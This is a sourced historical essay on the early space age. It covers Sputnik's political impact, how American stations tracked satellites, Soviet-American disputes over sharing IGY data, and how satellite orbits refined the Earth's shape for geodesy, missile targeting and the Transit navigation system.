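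Khrushchev quickly used the reaction to his advantage. He said that military aircraft belonged in museums and told James Reston of the *New York Times* that a "rocket war" would destroy the United States. Secrecy made these boasts more effective, because foreigners knew how much the satellites weighed but did not know about the broken warhead containers, the failed launches or the plans for deployment. At a military parade in late 1957, the Soviet army showed foreign observers several of its shorter-range missiles for the first time, but not the R-7.

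Many Americans took Sputnik as evidence of a Soviet ICBM, as Khrushchev wanted. Newspapers in Chicago and Los Angeles treated it that way, and Senator Richard Russell told Congress that the Russians had "beyond a doubt" a missile that could carry hydrogen bombs across oceans. American secrecy made the alarm worse. On 21 October the magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that radars in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missiles for two years, and its editor was furious that the government had kept this from the public. Clifford Furnas, who had sat on the committee that chose Vanguard and had later run research at the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that the extreme secrecy about American missiles was unnecessary. He thought people would have had more confidence if they had known more.

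James Killian, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote to the president on 28 December that the United States was probably behind, but only because it had started much later, and that its progress was impressive. But politicians and journalists came to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in ICBMs, and some press reports credited Moscow with hundreds of working launchers. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

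Sputnik was only one source of this fear. It proved that the Soviet Union could build an intercontinental rocket, and Americans, including intelligence analysts, then had to guess how many it would build. In a June 1961 estimate, analysts explained that large missiles were new to both countries, so American experience was an uncertain guide to how fast the Soviets would deploy theirs (CIA 1961). The U-2 had photographed Tyuratam in August 1957 but did not return until 1959, and regular coverage of the missile sites began only with the reconnaissance satellites of 1960. By 1963 American officials were asking one another what had happened to the missile gap.

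## Tracking satellites and exchanging their data

A country could track another's satellite without permission, using receivers, cameras and a lot of calculation, but it needed the launching country's help to read the satellite's instruments. Soviet and American delegates argued for most of the IGY about how much help each side owed the other.

### Finding a small object in the sky

Most upper-air scientists advised Vanguard's engineers to track their satellite by telescope. A satellite is visible through a telescope only in a clear sky near dawn and dusk, when the ground is dark but the satellite is in sunlight. According to NASA's *The Tracking Systems*, Richard Tousey of the Naval Research Laboratory agreed that the satellite would be visible through a telescope pointed the right way, but he put the chance of finding it at one in a million. The laboratory therefore designed a 13-ounce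 radio transmitter for the satellite, with a power of a hundredth of a watt at 108 megahertz, and built a network called Minitrack to receive its signal.

A Minitrack station measured the satellite's direction with pairs of antennas. Unless the satellite is exactly midway between them, its signal reaches one antenna slightly before the other, so the two received waves are out of step. This lag, counted in wavelengths, is:

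lag = (d ÷ λ) × sin θ

Here d is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength and θ is the satellite's angle from the vertical along the line of the pair. At 108 megahertz the wavelength is about 9 feet, so antennas 500 feet apart are about 55 wavelengths apart. When the satellite is nearly overhead, the lag changes by about one wave for each degree the satellite moves. An instrument that reads to a hundredth of a wave can measure the angle to about a hundredth of a degree, or some 300 feet at a height of 300 miles. But it cannot count whole waves, so a 500-foot pair alone leaves dozens of possible angles. Closer pairs, 64 and 12 feet apart, gave rougher readings that showed which angle was right. Some pairs ran north to south and others east to west, and their combined readings gave the satellite's direction.

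The laboratory first planned four stations and a prototype, but the network grew to fourteen installations. Most of the main stations stood in a line down the Americas near the 75th meridian, across the path of any satellite launched from Florida. John Mengel, who led the work, expected them to detect 90 percent of passes above 300 miles. Military organizations ran much of this scientific network. US Army personnel operated five stations in Latin America, and Australia's Weapons Research Establishment built and ran the one at Woomera.

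The stations sent their readings by teletype to a computing center in Washington, where an IBM 704 calculated the orbit from them. IBM charged $900,000 for six weeks of full-time use and agreed to compute the orbits of the first three satellites for free. Within seven to nine hours of a launch, the computer could predict the satellite's position for every minute of the next week or more. The Soviet Union was less well prepared to follow Sputnik 1. Its rocket lacked the usual equipment for monitoring a missile's path, and The Space Review reports that radio stations therefore couldn't measure the orbit precisely.

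Fred Whipple, the director of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in Massachusetts, ran the American optical program. He planned twelve stations, from Spain to Hawaii, each with a large Baker-Nunn camera that would photograph satellites against the stars. The cameras were late, partly because the company making their optics had bid too low and was reluctant to pay overtime on a job that would lose money. In October 1957 Richard Porter, the chairman of the American satellite panel, asked whether to cancel them. The panel kept the program, and Porter persuaded the Smithsonian to raise the price enough for the company to break even. The first camera began operating in New Mexico in November, but the full network was not running until June 1958.

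The camera operators had to know roughly where to point. Whipple recruited amateurs to help, though some of his colleagues expected them to be too few and too unreliable. About 8,000 people eventually joined his Project Moonwatch, in 250 teams equipped with binoculars and small telescopes. They reported their sightings to the observatory, which used the reports to predict later passes.

Radar could detect an object that carried no transmitter. In October 1957 the new 250-foot radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in England detected radar echoes from the rocket that had followed Sputnik into orbit. The rocket was much larger than the satellite, and most people who thought they had seen Sputnik had probably seen the rocket.

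### A signal for anyone with a receiver

Sputnik transmitted at about 20 and 40 megahertz, but Minitrack's antennas were built for 108. On 5 October John Hagen, Vanguard's director, told the IGY conference in Washington that his engineers were quickly modifying some stations to receive the 40-megahertz signal. By the next day they had converted six of ten stations, according to a 1958 magazine report reproduced by RF Cafe. Tracking was less accurate at 40 megahertz than at 108, because antennas 500 feet apart measure angles less than half as finely and the ionosphere bends the signal about seven times as much.

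*Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year (1957-1958)* (James, 2025) quotes a headline from the Washington *Evening Star*, "Russians Tricked U.S. Scientists on Megacycle Band". The accusation was unfair, because Bardin's August letter had given the Americans the frequencies.

The lower frequencies also had advantages. Ordinary short-wave receivers could pick them up, and the ionosphere's effect on them was worth measuring. Signals at around 20 megahertz can travel far beyond the horizon between the ionosphere and the ground. The Space Review reports that listeners usually heard Sputnik from 6,000 to 8,000 kilometers away, and sometimes from twice as far. Sputnik's transmitter was also a hundred times as powerful as the one planned for Vanguard. ARRL's *Sputnik 1’s 60th Anniversary is October 4* (2017), a notice from the American amateur radio association, gives the transmitter's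 power as one watt and adds that WWV, the US government's time station, suspended its nighttime broadcasts at 20 megahertz to avoid interfering.

Aboard the USS *Glacier*, Van Allen at first assumed that the ship's equipment could not receive Sputnik, because he expected a signal as weak as the one the Americans had planned. In his account, which Walsh prints, a young radioman named David Armbrust then found the signal on one of the ship's communications receivers. Van Allen fetched an oscilloscope to look at it, and another passenger brought a tape recorder. In his log, Van Allen complained about the "high-brow" American choice of 108 megahertz, which put the American signal out of reach of most amateurs. The Naval Research Laboratory had designed a simplified tracking station for amateurs, but each cost about $5,000.

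The Soviet Union had trained radio amateurs at about 25 places to listen for its satellite. Those at Khabarovsk and Magadan, in the far east of the country, supplied some of the first evidence that it had reached orbit. Foreign listeners picked up the signal without such training. On the night of the launch, Homer Newell, Porter and others gathered at the American IGY office and marked each reported reception on a map. American Spacecraft includes Newell's recollection that they had a good idea of the orbit within a few hours. A scientist at Tokyo University later tried to use the orbits of the first two Sputniks to work out the secret launch site and the exact launch times.

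### What the Washington conference asked for

The conference began on 30 September, and delegates spent the week before Sputnik discussing what each country should share. The minutes, which Walsh found in Van Allen's papers, show that the delegates treated some kinds of data differently from others.

The Americans and Soviets agreed most easily about orbits. The working group on satellites unanimously recommended that both countries quickly distribute their first sightings and then the orbital elements. The Americans would send theirs to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the Soviets would send theirs to Whipple's observatory. Neither government gave up much by sharing this data, and Moscow even published predictions. Harford notes that on 6 October *Pravda* listed the times when Sputnik's rocket would be visible over Soviet cities, and over Detroit and Washington.

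Soviet delegates, however, would not give a launch date, telling the Americans in effect that they would not cackle until they had laid their egg. The morning after the Soviet launch, their leader, Blagonravov, chided his hosts for talking so much about a satellite they had not yet launched. Newell thought this missed the point, because the Americans had described their plans so that scientists elsewhere could prepare to track the satellite and make matching observations.

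Sharing telemetry was harder. W. T. Blackband, a British delegate, pointed out that a Soviet satellite would pass over his country. He asked both sides to say in advance how many channels their satellites would use, what each would carry and how to convert the signals into measurements. The Soviet delegation gave only the first satellite's two frequencies. It said later satellites' frequencies would depend on how well the first ones worked and on the conference's recommendations, which it wanted supported by "detailed and specific reasons".

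The Americans published the key to the signals from their first satellite, Explorer 1. Time reported in early 1958 that amateurs and professional stations around the world were picking up its signals and sending in reports. A station in Tokyo recorded a sudden rise in cosmic rays, to as much as five times the normal level. By then Sputnik 2 had stopped transmitting, and its code was still secret.

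The working group on rocketry discussed launch vehicles. The Americans had drafted a two-page form for every research rocket fired during the IGY, covering the type of rocket, the time and place of launch, the equipment on board and the first results. The Soviet delegate, A. M. Kasatkin, accepted a shortened version in principle but asked for a day to study it. He then agreed to complete it for weather rockets, but said that for "geophysical rockets" his country would describe only the experiments and their containers.

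Walsh takes this to mean that Moscow would limit its information on satellites, but Kasatkin was more likely protecting large sounding rockets, which were often converted missiles. "Geophysical rocket" was the usual Soviet term for these, and satellites had their own working group. On the American side, Van Allen told Walsh that he and his colleagues also understood, under "sort of an honor system", that they must not discuss their rockets' performance or some of the electronics.

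The rocketry group asked countries to circulate the completed forms within two weeks of each launch. It left the release of raw data to whoever had launched the rocket, and expected processed results to appear in scientific journals. *Time* reported that an IGY rule gave a country eight months to publish its satellite data after receiving them.

### The World Data Centers

Copies of IGY observations were supposed to go to the World Data Centers. During the Second World War, scientists had lost access to much of the material from the polar year of 1932–33, and some of it had disappeared, so the IGY's planners wanted duplicates in several countries. Center A consisted of institutions across the United States, Center B was in the Soviet Union, and Center C was divided between Europe and Japan.

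James counts 27 locations for the centers at the start and judges the system a success. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes research by the historian Elena Aronova, who calls the centers gigantic copying archives. In her account, geophysical data had such military value that they became an "exchange currency" between the two powers. Walsh writes that the centers did not materialize during the IGY, which is wrong for the program as a whole but nearer the truth for satellites. A later NASA catalogue shows that even long after the IGY, the centers' rocket and satellite sections held orbital data and published reports but did not normally receive raw or calibrated instrument readings.

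### Agreeing to differ

The Washington conference ended without settling all the rules for satellites. In January 1958 Archibald Day, the British coordinator of the IGY, went to Moscow to finish the guide that would tell countries what to send to the data centers. His hosts gave him their own revisions and discussed them constructively, but then sent another version, which they said they would "stick to". Day accepted what he called the "two programme principle", under which the two countries would follow different rules. In April, with the guide almost ready to print, he was still proposing further talks.

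The delegates argued over whether a country that recorded another country's satellite had to send the original tapes to the country that launched it, and how soon, but they never settled either question. The issue mattered more to the Soviet Union than to the United States, which had stations in South America, South Africa and Australia. The Soviet Union had no comparable network in the southern hemisphere and depended on foreigners to record its satellites there.

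The IGY's committee, CSAGI, met in Moscow from 31 July to 9 August 1958, and a working group under Newell tried again. Scientists shared results in 77 papers at the meeting, but in his closing address Newell admitted that the existing agreements were "too general to be workable" and that his group had failed to produce more detailed ones. The final text of the guide, published in 1959, did not resolve the disagreement.

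A plan to exchange equipment also came to nothing. The Washington conference had recommended it, and in January 1958 an IGY working group drew up a list. The Americans would offer an Aerobee sounding rocket, a mass spectrometer, magnetometers and satellite radio equipment. The Soviets would offer a weather rocket, spectrographs, magnetometers and an X-ray instrument for studying the Sun's outer atmosphere. Both sides would offer solar power supplies. Herbert Friedman of the Naval Research Laboratory, who chaired the group, asked the American IGY committee on 3 February to seek the government's approval. Van Allen told Walsh that, as far as he knew, no exchange ever took place.

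Friedman had already obtained some Soviet equipment on his own. While he was in Leningrad for a conference in November 1957, his hosts took him to see a cutaway model of Sputnik 2 at a trade fair. He wrote down the serial numbers of its two Geiger tubes, which detect radiation. The next day he saw an identical tube in the window of a shop that supplied schools, and bought two for a ruble. The detectors were evidently not secret, although the code for reading their signals was. When he got home, a naval intelligence officer borrowed the tubes, still wrapped in pages of *Pravda*, and told him that the CIA had learned nothing about Sputnik 2.

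### The Sputnik 2 recordings

Sputnik 2 carried Geiger tubes because the physicist Sergei Vernov had persuaded Korolev to install them. *Discovering Earth's radiation belts* (Baker and Panasyuk, 2017) explains that Vernov's team could not get the readings the satellite took outside Soviet territory. The satellite flew lower over the Soviet Union and highest over Australia, where it passed through the belts of trapped radiation that Van Allen announced the following May.

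On 7 November Vernov's counters recorded an unexpected rise in radiation. He attributed it to a small solar flare, but the satellite had probably entered the edge of a radiation belt. Australian scientists had recorded signals containing measurements from greater heights, which could have shown him that the radiation increased with altitude. They asked Moscow for the code needed to read the signals, but Moscow refused. The Soviets then demanded the recordings and the Australians refused, so neither side could read these measurements. NASA's *Explorers 1 and 3* gives a shorter account that agrees about the Soviet refusal.

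Baker and Panasyuk blame the general secrecy of Soviet science, but there may also have been a more specific reason. Sputnik 2 stayed attached to its rocket, and the rocket that carried Sputnik 1 had its own telemetry system, Tral, which kept working in orbit. If Sputnik 2's instruments used Tral too, the code might have helped foreigners read the signals from Soviet missile tests. The published accounts do not explain why Australia kept its recordings, though it had little reason to hand them over without getting something in return.

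Without the two refusals, Vernov could have had the Australian readings before Explorer 1 was launched, and months before Van Allen's announcement. Soviet scientists might still have missed the discovery, because Vernov would have had to interpret the readings correctly. Van Allen's team was puzzled when Explorer 1's counter fell to zero at high altitudes. Carl McIlwain, a graduate student, realized that intense radiation could overwhelm the counter, and he tested the idea with an X-ray source. Even then, Van Allen first thought the particles were the kind that cause auroras.

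Harford emphasizes a different failure, the broken tape recorder on Sputnik 3. It was meant to store readings from the parts of the orbit out of range of Soviet stations. The recorder had given trouble before launch, and the scientists wanted a delay, but its engineer blamed electrical interference in the test room and Korolev let the launch go ahead. The recorder's failure kept Soviet scientists from mapping the radiation around the whole Earth. It cannot explain why they lost the original discovery to Van Allen, who announced it two weeks before Sputnik 3 went up.

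Van Allen did not think that better access to foreign data explained why his group had come first. The best evidence for his view is Explorer 3, launched in March 1958 with a working tape recorder. It stored readings from complete orbits and sent them down on command, so the team did not need foreign scientists to fill the gaps. But Explorer 1 had no recorder and could send readings only when it was within range of a station. Many of those stations were abroad, where other governments had either let the United States build them or built them themselves. Van Allen may therefore be right that recordings supplied by foreigners were not decisive, but foreign cooperation had still given his group an advantage. The refusals could also have harmed Vernov, despite Van Allen's success.

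Relations with the Australians later improved. *Radiation Observations with Satellite 1958δ Over Australia* (Herz, Ogilvie and Olley, 1959), published in *Nature*, reported radiation measurements from Sputnik 3. It cited information that Aleksandr Chudakov, one of Vernov's colleagues, had circulated privately, so private contact between scientists had apparently achieved some of what the official negotiations had failed to achieve.

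### Private channels and intelligence officers

Van Allen's group in Iowa learned about Soviet research mainly from conferences, journals and newspapers. Ernest Ray, a physicist in the group who could read Russian, translated the science reports in *Pravda*. One long article on Sputnik 3 impressed Van Allen with its detail. Journals gave the exact figures he needed, but they took so long to arrive and be translated that he read some 1958 Soviet papers only in 1960. He published his own results in *Nature* to avoid delays, because it printed papers in about thirty days, while some journals took six to eight months.

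He also wrote to Soviet scientists and almost never got an answer. When he met them later, they told him that his letters had arrived, so he concluded that censors had stopped the replies. In May 1960 he openly proposed a trade to Leonid Sedov, the public spokesman for Soviet space research. He cabled, "Respectfully request telemetry code of new Sputnik", and offered his own recording of the satellite's signals in return. Moscow and the Australians had failed to agree on the same exchange in 1957.

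In-person meetings were more productive. Van Allen went to a physics conference in Moscow in the summer of 1959 expecting secrecy, but found that he "couldn't get them to stop talking". Sedov invited him to give a two-hour seminar at the Academy of Sciences. Van Allen was uneasy about driving alone to the outskirts of the city, so he took two colleagues, reasoning that somebody would notice if all three disappeared. That November Sedov and four others visited his laboratory in Iowa. Van Allen wrote in his notes on the visitors that he had "no information" about one man. The group toured the workrooms and lectured on Soviet space research.

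Both governments took an interest in these contacts. Before the Moscow trip, a man who said he represented the US government came to the office of Van Allen, who presumed he was from the CIA. The visitor wanted the names of important people in the Soviet space program, the location of its launch sites and an opinion of its quality. After the trip, three agents questioned Van Allen in a Washington hotel room with the radio playing, apparently in case the room was bugged. In September another visitor left him a list of ten questions, including one about any occasion when the Soviets had seemed evasive. The visits continued about once a year for four or five years.

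Van Allen was happy to help and believed he never knew anything worth reporting. Still, the questions show that Soviet officials had some reason for caution, since a colleague's account of a laboratory visit could end up in an intelligence file. The CIA also dealt directly with the IGY's American organizers. In February 1958 its officials met with the National Science Foundation to discuss how to handle an IGY report by one of the agency's divisions, according to the CIA's *Agreement with NSF, Commerce and IGY Committee* (1958).

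Yuri Galperin, a Soviet physicist who had interpreted at Van Allen's seminar, told Walsh that the authorities monitored and censored anything connected with rockets, satellites or secret industries. He considered this normal for the time, and said that he and his colleagues could freely publish physics results that didn't touch on weapons. Vernov and Van Allen talked at least once without interpreters, over dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1960. They discussed their work in slow English, and as far as they knew, nobody from either intelligence service was present.

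## Satellite measurements of the Earth's shape and missile targeting

The orbital data that Soviet and American delegates had so easily agreed to share also had a military use. A satellite's orbit slowly changes in ways that depend on the Earth's shape and gravity, and missile designers needed to know both. Geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's size, shape and gravity field, was an old international science, but in the United States the armed services now paid for much of it. They let scientists publish some results and classified others, and they changed their minds about one satellite after its planners had assumed it would be open.

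### Launch site and target on one map

Nobody can correct a ballistic missile's course once its engines stop, so the crew must know the distance and direction to the target before launch. Engineers calculate both from the coordinates of the launch site and the target, which must belong to the same coordinate system.

In the 1950s, national maps usually did not share a coordinate system. Surveyors had built each map outward from a starting point, triangle by triangle, forming a network called a datum. The North American datum started at Meade's Ranch in Kansas. In hearings printed in *Project ANNA* (U.S. House Committee on Science and Astronautics, 1962), Lieutenant Commander Mark Macomber of the Navy explained that surveyors knew where every point in the country lay relative to the ranch, but not where the ranch lay relative to the Earth's center. The whole network could therefore be displaced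 from Europe's or the Soviet Union's. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, counted 14 separate systems in the world.

Surveyors could not extend triangulation across an ocean, and star sightings were only a partial substitute. An astronomer finds latitude by measuring a star's angle from the vertical, using a plumb line or a level to find the vertical. Mountains and dense rock pull a plumb line slightly aside, an error called the deflection of the vertical. One second of arc corresponds to about 31 meters on the ground, so a deflection of 20 seconds moves the calculated position by about 600 meters.

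Gravity also bends the missile's path. A guidance system measures acceleration but cannot detect gravity, so engineers have to give it a model of the Earth's pull. By a rough calculation, the bulge at the equator can move the impact point of a thirty-minute flight by ten kilometers or more, compared with a flight around a perfect sphere. A one percent error in the bulge's pull would then move the impact point by a hundred meters or more.

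Macomber told the subcommittee that the positions of American tracking stations on other continents might be wrong by 500 to 1,000 feet. He called this estimate nearly meaningless, because nobody had measured large parts of the world. He was speaking more than four years after the first satellites were launched, so the errors had presumably been larger before the launches.

### Captured surveys and a reworded contract

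American geodesists had been studying Soviet territory from afar since the end of the Second World War. The historian John Cloud recounts in *American Cartographic Transformations during the Cold War* (2002) that the Army sent a team under the geodesist Floyd Hough to Europe in October 1944 to collect German maps and instruments. On 17 April 1945 the team found the German Army's geodetic archives in a warehouse at Saalfeld. The archives included precise surveys that the Germans had made deep inside the Soviet Union during the war, and older surveys by German geodesists seeking a route for the Trans-Siberian Railroad. Hough's team shipped home 90 tons of material in all. The Army soon made much of it public but kept the Saalfeld discovery secret for about half a century.

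Ohio State University received some of these papers. *Crossing the Olentangy River* (Cloud, 2000) describes the mapping research laboratory that the university founded in 1947, almost entirely with Air Force money. In May 1948 its staff helped time a solar eclipse from several places along the Moon's shadow, hoping to measure the distance between Asia and the Aleutian Islands. The Air Force noted in a report on the plan that the result would help in firing long-range missiles.

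In 1951 the Ohio group proposed collecting gravity measurements from the whole world, at a cost of $150,000 a year for three years. A century earlier, the mathematician George Stokes had shown how to use such measurements to calculate the shape of the geoid, the surface that sea level would follow if it continued under the land. A plumb line hangs at right angles to the geoid. With the geoid and the deflections, geodesists could correct the national datums and join them together.

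The Air Force offered a smaller contract, classified "Confidential", to map the deflection of the vertical in Eurasia east of a line through Leningrad, Moscow and Stalingrad. The scientists accepted the purpose but objected to writing it down, because they needed measurements from foreign colleagues who would not contribute to a secret project. They suggested a contract that named no territory, and the Air Force agreed in March 1953. The new contract was for data on areas "designated by the Contracting Officer". The group could publish reports on the world in general, but reports on the priority areas would be classified.

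The worldwide research had a real scientific purpose, as the IGY satellite would. The arrangement hid only the sponsor's main aim, which was to target missiles at the Soviet Union. Foreign scientists who sent in their gravity readings were helping with this, and the contract was worded so that it would not reveal this to them.

The planners of the first American satellite had the same use in mind. In *A Scientific Satellite Program*, the 1955 proposal that became Vanguard, the Naval Research Laboratory's engineers wrote that a first satellite would be most useful for geodesy. In the technical annex to NSC 5520, the National Security Council's advisers listed better measurements of the relative positions of the continents, the Earth's radius and average gravity over long distances under "Scientific Values". They added under "Military Values" that some of the scientific items were clearly relevant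 to missiles.

### What the drift of an orbit reveals

If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the plane of a satellite's orbit would keep almost the same direction among the stars. The real Earth is about 21 kilometers larger in radius at the equator than at the poles, and the extra material pulls the satellite toward the plane of the equator. The orbit does not tip over, for the same reason that a leaning top does not fall while it spins. Instead its plane swivels around the Earth's axis. The node, the point where the satellite crosses the equator going north, drifts westward if the satellite is traveling east. The rate is:

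dΩ/dt = −(3/2) · J₂ · n · (R/a)² · cos i ÷ (1 − e²)²

Here Ω is the direction of the node among the stars, J₂ measures the gravitational effect of the bulge, and n is the satellite's average angular speed. R is the Earth's radius at the equator, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, i is the orbit's inclination, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle.

Vanguard 1 circled the Earth in about 134.2 minutes, which makes n 3,863 degrees a day. Half the length of its orbit was 8,683 kilometers, so R/a was 0.7345 and its square 0.540. The inclination was 34.25 degrees, with a cosine of 0.827, and e was 0.19. With the modern value of J₂, 0.0010826, the formula gives:

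dΩ/dt = −1.5 × 0.0010826 × 3,863 × 0.540 × 0.827 ÷ 0.929 ≈ −3.0 degrees a day

The plane of the orbit therefore turned all the way around in about four months. Geodesists worked in the other direction. They measured the drift, solved for J₂ and then calculated the flattening, the fraction by which the polar radius is shorter than the equatorial one:

flattening ≈ (3/2) · J₂ + m/2

In this formula, m is the outward acceleration from the Earth's spin at the equator divided by gravity there, which is about 1/290. The result is roughly 1/298.6, and smaller corrections bring it to 1/298.3.

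Western geodesists had generally used 1/297 for the Earth's flattening. The difference amounts to only about 94 meters in the height of the bulge, but it changes the predicted drift of Vanguard's orbit by nearly 0.03 degrees a day. After a hundred days, the satellite would cross the equator almost three degrees, or 300 kilometers, from where the old figure put it. Trackers would almost certainly notice an error that large. Ground surveyors, by contrast, had to measure the Earth's curve along chains of triangles thousands of kilometers long, and their plumb lines were off by unknown amounts.

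### The flattening and the pear shape

The first improvement came in 1958, when the British analysts Robert Merson and Desmond King-Hele, at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, used the orbit of the Soviet satellite Sputnik 2 to calculate a flattening of about 1/298.1. They needed only the satellite's position, not its telemetry. Representative George Miller told the House hearings that a leading British scientist, Edward Appleton, had boasted of having "milked Sputnik dry" of information the Russians did not know how to gather. This was an exaggeration as far as the flattening was concerned, because Soviet surveyors had been using a figure of 1/298.3 since the 1940s. The satellites brought Western geodesists to a value their Soviet colleagues already had.

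Vanguard 1 was better for this work than any Sputnik. Its orbit never came lower than about 650 kilometers, where there is little air to disturb it, and its solar-powered transmitter lasted for years. Khrushchev had mocked the satellite as a grapefruit, but its small size did not matter because scientists were measuring its path. From that path, they calculated that the Earth's flattening was about 1/298.3. Time's *Space Surge* reported that scientists concluded from the smaller bulge that the Earth's interior was stiffer than they had believed.

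Vanguard also showed that the northern and southern hemispheres differ in shape. The lowest point of its orbit moved around the orbit about once every 80 days, passing over one hemisphere and then the other. Over the same period, the orbit became slightly longer and then slightly rounder. Its shape would have stayed nearly constant if the hemispheres had matched. According to Time's *Earth's Bulges*, Ann Eckels of NASA's theoretical division first noticed signs of this in the summer of 1958. Her colleague John O'Keefe presented the explanation to the American Physical Society early in 1959, and the two published it with Robert Squires (O'Keefe, Eckels and Squires, *Vanguard measurements give pear-shaped component of earth's figure*, 1959).

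Newspapers called the Earth pear-shaped. Once the ordinary flattening is set aside, sea level stands about 15 meters higher than expected at the North Pole and about 15 meters lower at the South Pole, with a shallow trough around the northern middle latitudes. Vanguard could reveal so small a difference because the effect builds up over many orbits. The change in e is approximately:

½ · (J₃ ÷ J₂) · (R/a) · sin i

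J₃, which measures the difference between the hemispheres, has a magnitude of about 0.0000024. Multiplying this by the Earth's radius gives the 15 meters. For Vanguard, the formula gives a change of about 0.00046, which raised and lowered the lowest point of the orbit by about four kilometers.

Both results were published openly, and they contradicted geodesists' assumption that the continents and ocean floors float in balance on the material below. If that were so, the Earth's gravity would show no large-scale unevenness of this kind. In a 1978 letter quoted by Cloud, O'Keefe wrote that Vanguard's results "swept this whole philosophy into limbo". The Ohio group's director, Weikko Heiskanen, had based his method of mapping the geoid on this assumption.

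### The World Geodetic System

In 1960 the American armed services combined their research into the World Geodetic System 1960, a single set of coordinates with its origin at the Earth's center of mass. According to an Army training text on *The World Geodetic System*, the Air Force took a leading part in the work because of its intercontinental missiles.

Satellites contributed less to this first version of the World Geodetic System than its date suggests. Cloud says it was based on gravity measured at the surface, comparisons of plumb lines with the stars, and surveys made with Shoran and Hiran. Shoran was a wartime radio system for bombing through overcast. Deborah Warner, a historian whose research Cloud draws on, has traced how surveyors adapted such equipment to measure long distances. The first version did adopt a flattening of 1/298.3, which agreed with the Vanguard result. Satellite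 observations became a major source only in the versions that the Defense Department began preparing in 1966. Citing Warner, Cloud ranks the system among the most important American intellectual achievements of the Cold War.

### From Sputnik's signal to Polaris

The most direct military use of Sputnik's orbit began by accident. In the days after the launch, William Guier and George Weiffenbach, physicists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, tuned in to the satellite's 20-megahertz signal. In *Genesis of Satellite Navigation*, they recall recording whole passes of the satellite on Guier's new home tape recorder, together with a radio time signal, "with nothing yet specifically in mind".

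The pitch of the signal fell as the satellite went by, as a train's whistle does. This is the Doppler effect. At 20 megahertz, a satellite approaching at 7 kilometers per second sounds about 470 cycles per second too high, and the same amount too low as it leaves. The total swing gave the physicists the satellite's speed. The steepness of the fall at the moment of closest approach gave its distance:

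rate of fall = f · v² ÷ (c · d)

Here f is the transmitted frequency, v the satellite's speed, c the speed of light and d the distance. At 500 kilometers the pitch drops by nearly 8 cycles per second every second, and at 1,000 kilometers by half as much. Guier and Weiffenbach found that they could calculate the orbit from a single station by fitting the entire curve. Sputnik 2 transmitted on two frequencies, which the ionosphere affects differently, so they could estimate its effect and remove it.

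Their colleague Frank McClure then reversed the method, reasoning that a listener who knew a satellite's orbit could work out their own position. The Navy badly needed such a method for its Polaris submarines, which were to fire ballistic missiles from underwater. A submarine navigates with instruments that add up its movements, and their errors grow with time. Any error in the submarine's position at launch carries over to the missile's point of impact. The National Research Council's *Navy's Needs in Space for Providing Future Capabilities* (2005) describes the accuracy of naval weapons before the space age as "appallingly poor", because crews did not know precisely where they or their targets were.

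The laboratory developed the idea into Transit, a set of satellites that broadcast a steady signal and their own orbital elements. A submarine only had to receive the signal, so it did not reveal itself. Richard Kershner, who led the development, writes in *Navigation Satellites* that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the first work.

Transit depended on geodesy. To tell a submarine where the satellite was, the ground stations had to predict its path many hours ahead, and the Earth's pear shape alone could move an orbit by kilometers. The laboratory's scientists could improve their model of gravity only by tracking satellites, but they needed accurate station positions to interpret the tracking, and an accurate orbit to find the station positions. *The Transit Satellite Geodesy Program* explains that they therefore had to correct the gravity model, station positions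 and orbit in turn, repeating the process many times.

The Doppler method was public by April 1960, when Guier and Weiffenbach published *A Satellite Doppler Navigation System* in an engineering journal. The paper showed that one satellite pass could fix a position to within half a mile. The American Institute of Physics puts the finished system's accuracy at about 200 meters, but mentions another account that gives 400. According to Penn State's *Satellite Positioning*, the system was classified in 1964 and released in 1967, after which civilians used it widely. Since the principle had already been published, the secrecy can have covered only the details needed to use the satellites. NOAA's *Entering the Space Age* recounts that surveyors later applied the same method to fixed points on land.

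### ANNA and ARGON

Scientists had wanted a satellite built for geodesy since the planning of the IGY. It would carry a flashing light, which astronomers on different continents could photograph against the stars at the same instant. Each photograph gives the direction from the camera to the flash, and the satellite's position is where the lines from two stations at known positions cross. A line from a third station, whose position is unknown, then helps locate that station. The Vanguard rocket could not lift such a light, so the project passed to NASA, which put it in its budget request in April 1959.

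Homer Newell, by then NASA's head of space science, told the House subcommittee that NASA had drawn up specifications and a plan for observers in many countries when, in mid-1960, the Defense Department recommended classifying the data. Newell chaired a joint panel of four NASA officials and four from the Pentagon that reviewed the recommendation. The NASA members, he said, did not think secrecy was fully justified, but felt unable to judge the military's case and did not press the point. In August the panel confirmed the recommendation, and NASA canceled its satellite.

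The armed services went ahead with their own geodetic satellite. They called it ANNA, for Army, Navy, NASA and Air Force, although NASA officially stayed out because of the secrecy. Under an agreement of September 1960, the Pentagon would secretly give NASA precise orbital data, and NASA would publish whatever scientific results it could without revealing the data. Scientists elsewhere therefore could not check the measurements behind NASA's reports on the shape of the Earth.

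The Pentagon opened the project on 27 April 1962, during an international space meeting in Washington, and NASA immediately invited foreign observatories to take part. Brown told the subcommittee that officials had feared giving an enemy better targeting information. A Soviet planner could already find any American city on a good public map, but might not know the exact relation between the American and Soviet datums, which ANNA would measure. Brown now believed, however, that published geodesy was already accurate enough for almost all military purposes, and that further improvement would not alter the military balance. He also accepted the argument against secrecy that a country could learn much of this from somebody else's satellite, as Sputnik had shown.

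Witnesses disagreed about how much harm the secrecy had done. James Van Allen had called the slow progress of the geodetic satellite almost "a national dereliction". Macomber blamed the delay on the difficulty of fitting a million-watt flash beside sensitive radio equipment, and denied that classification had slowed the work. He was defending his own project, but the dates partly support him. The first ANNA was not ready until May 1962, when its rocket failed, and the next reached orbit that October, so foreign scientists missed no data from a secret satellite. But foreign observatories lost nearly two years in which they could have prepared equipment and influenced the plan. John Nicolaides, who had worked on the project for the Navy before joining NASA, conceded that classification had shut out scientists without clearances and limited what ANNA could achieve.

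ANNA was also easier to release because it could locate only places where someone had set up a camera or a receiver. When Miller asked whether it would provide control points throughout the world, Macomber answered yes, "in any territory we can occupy". That excluded the Soviet Union, so the United States needed photographs taken from above to place a Soviet missile base on the new world grid.

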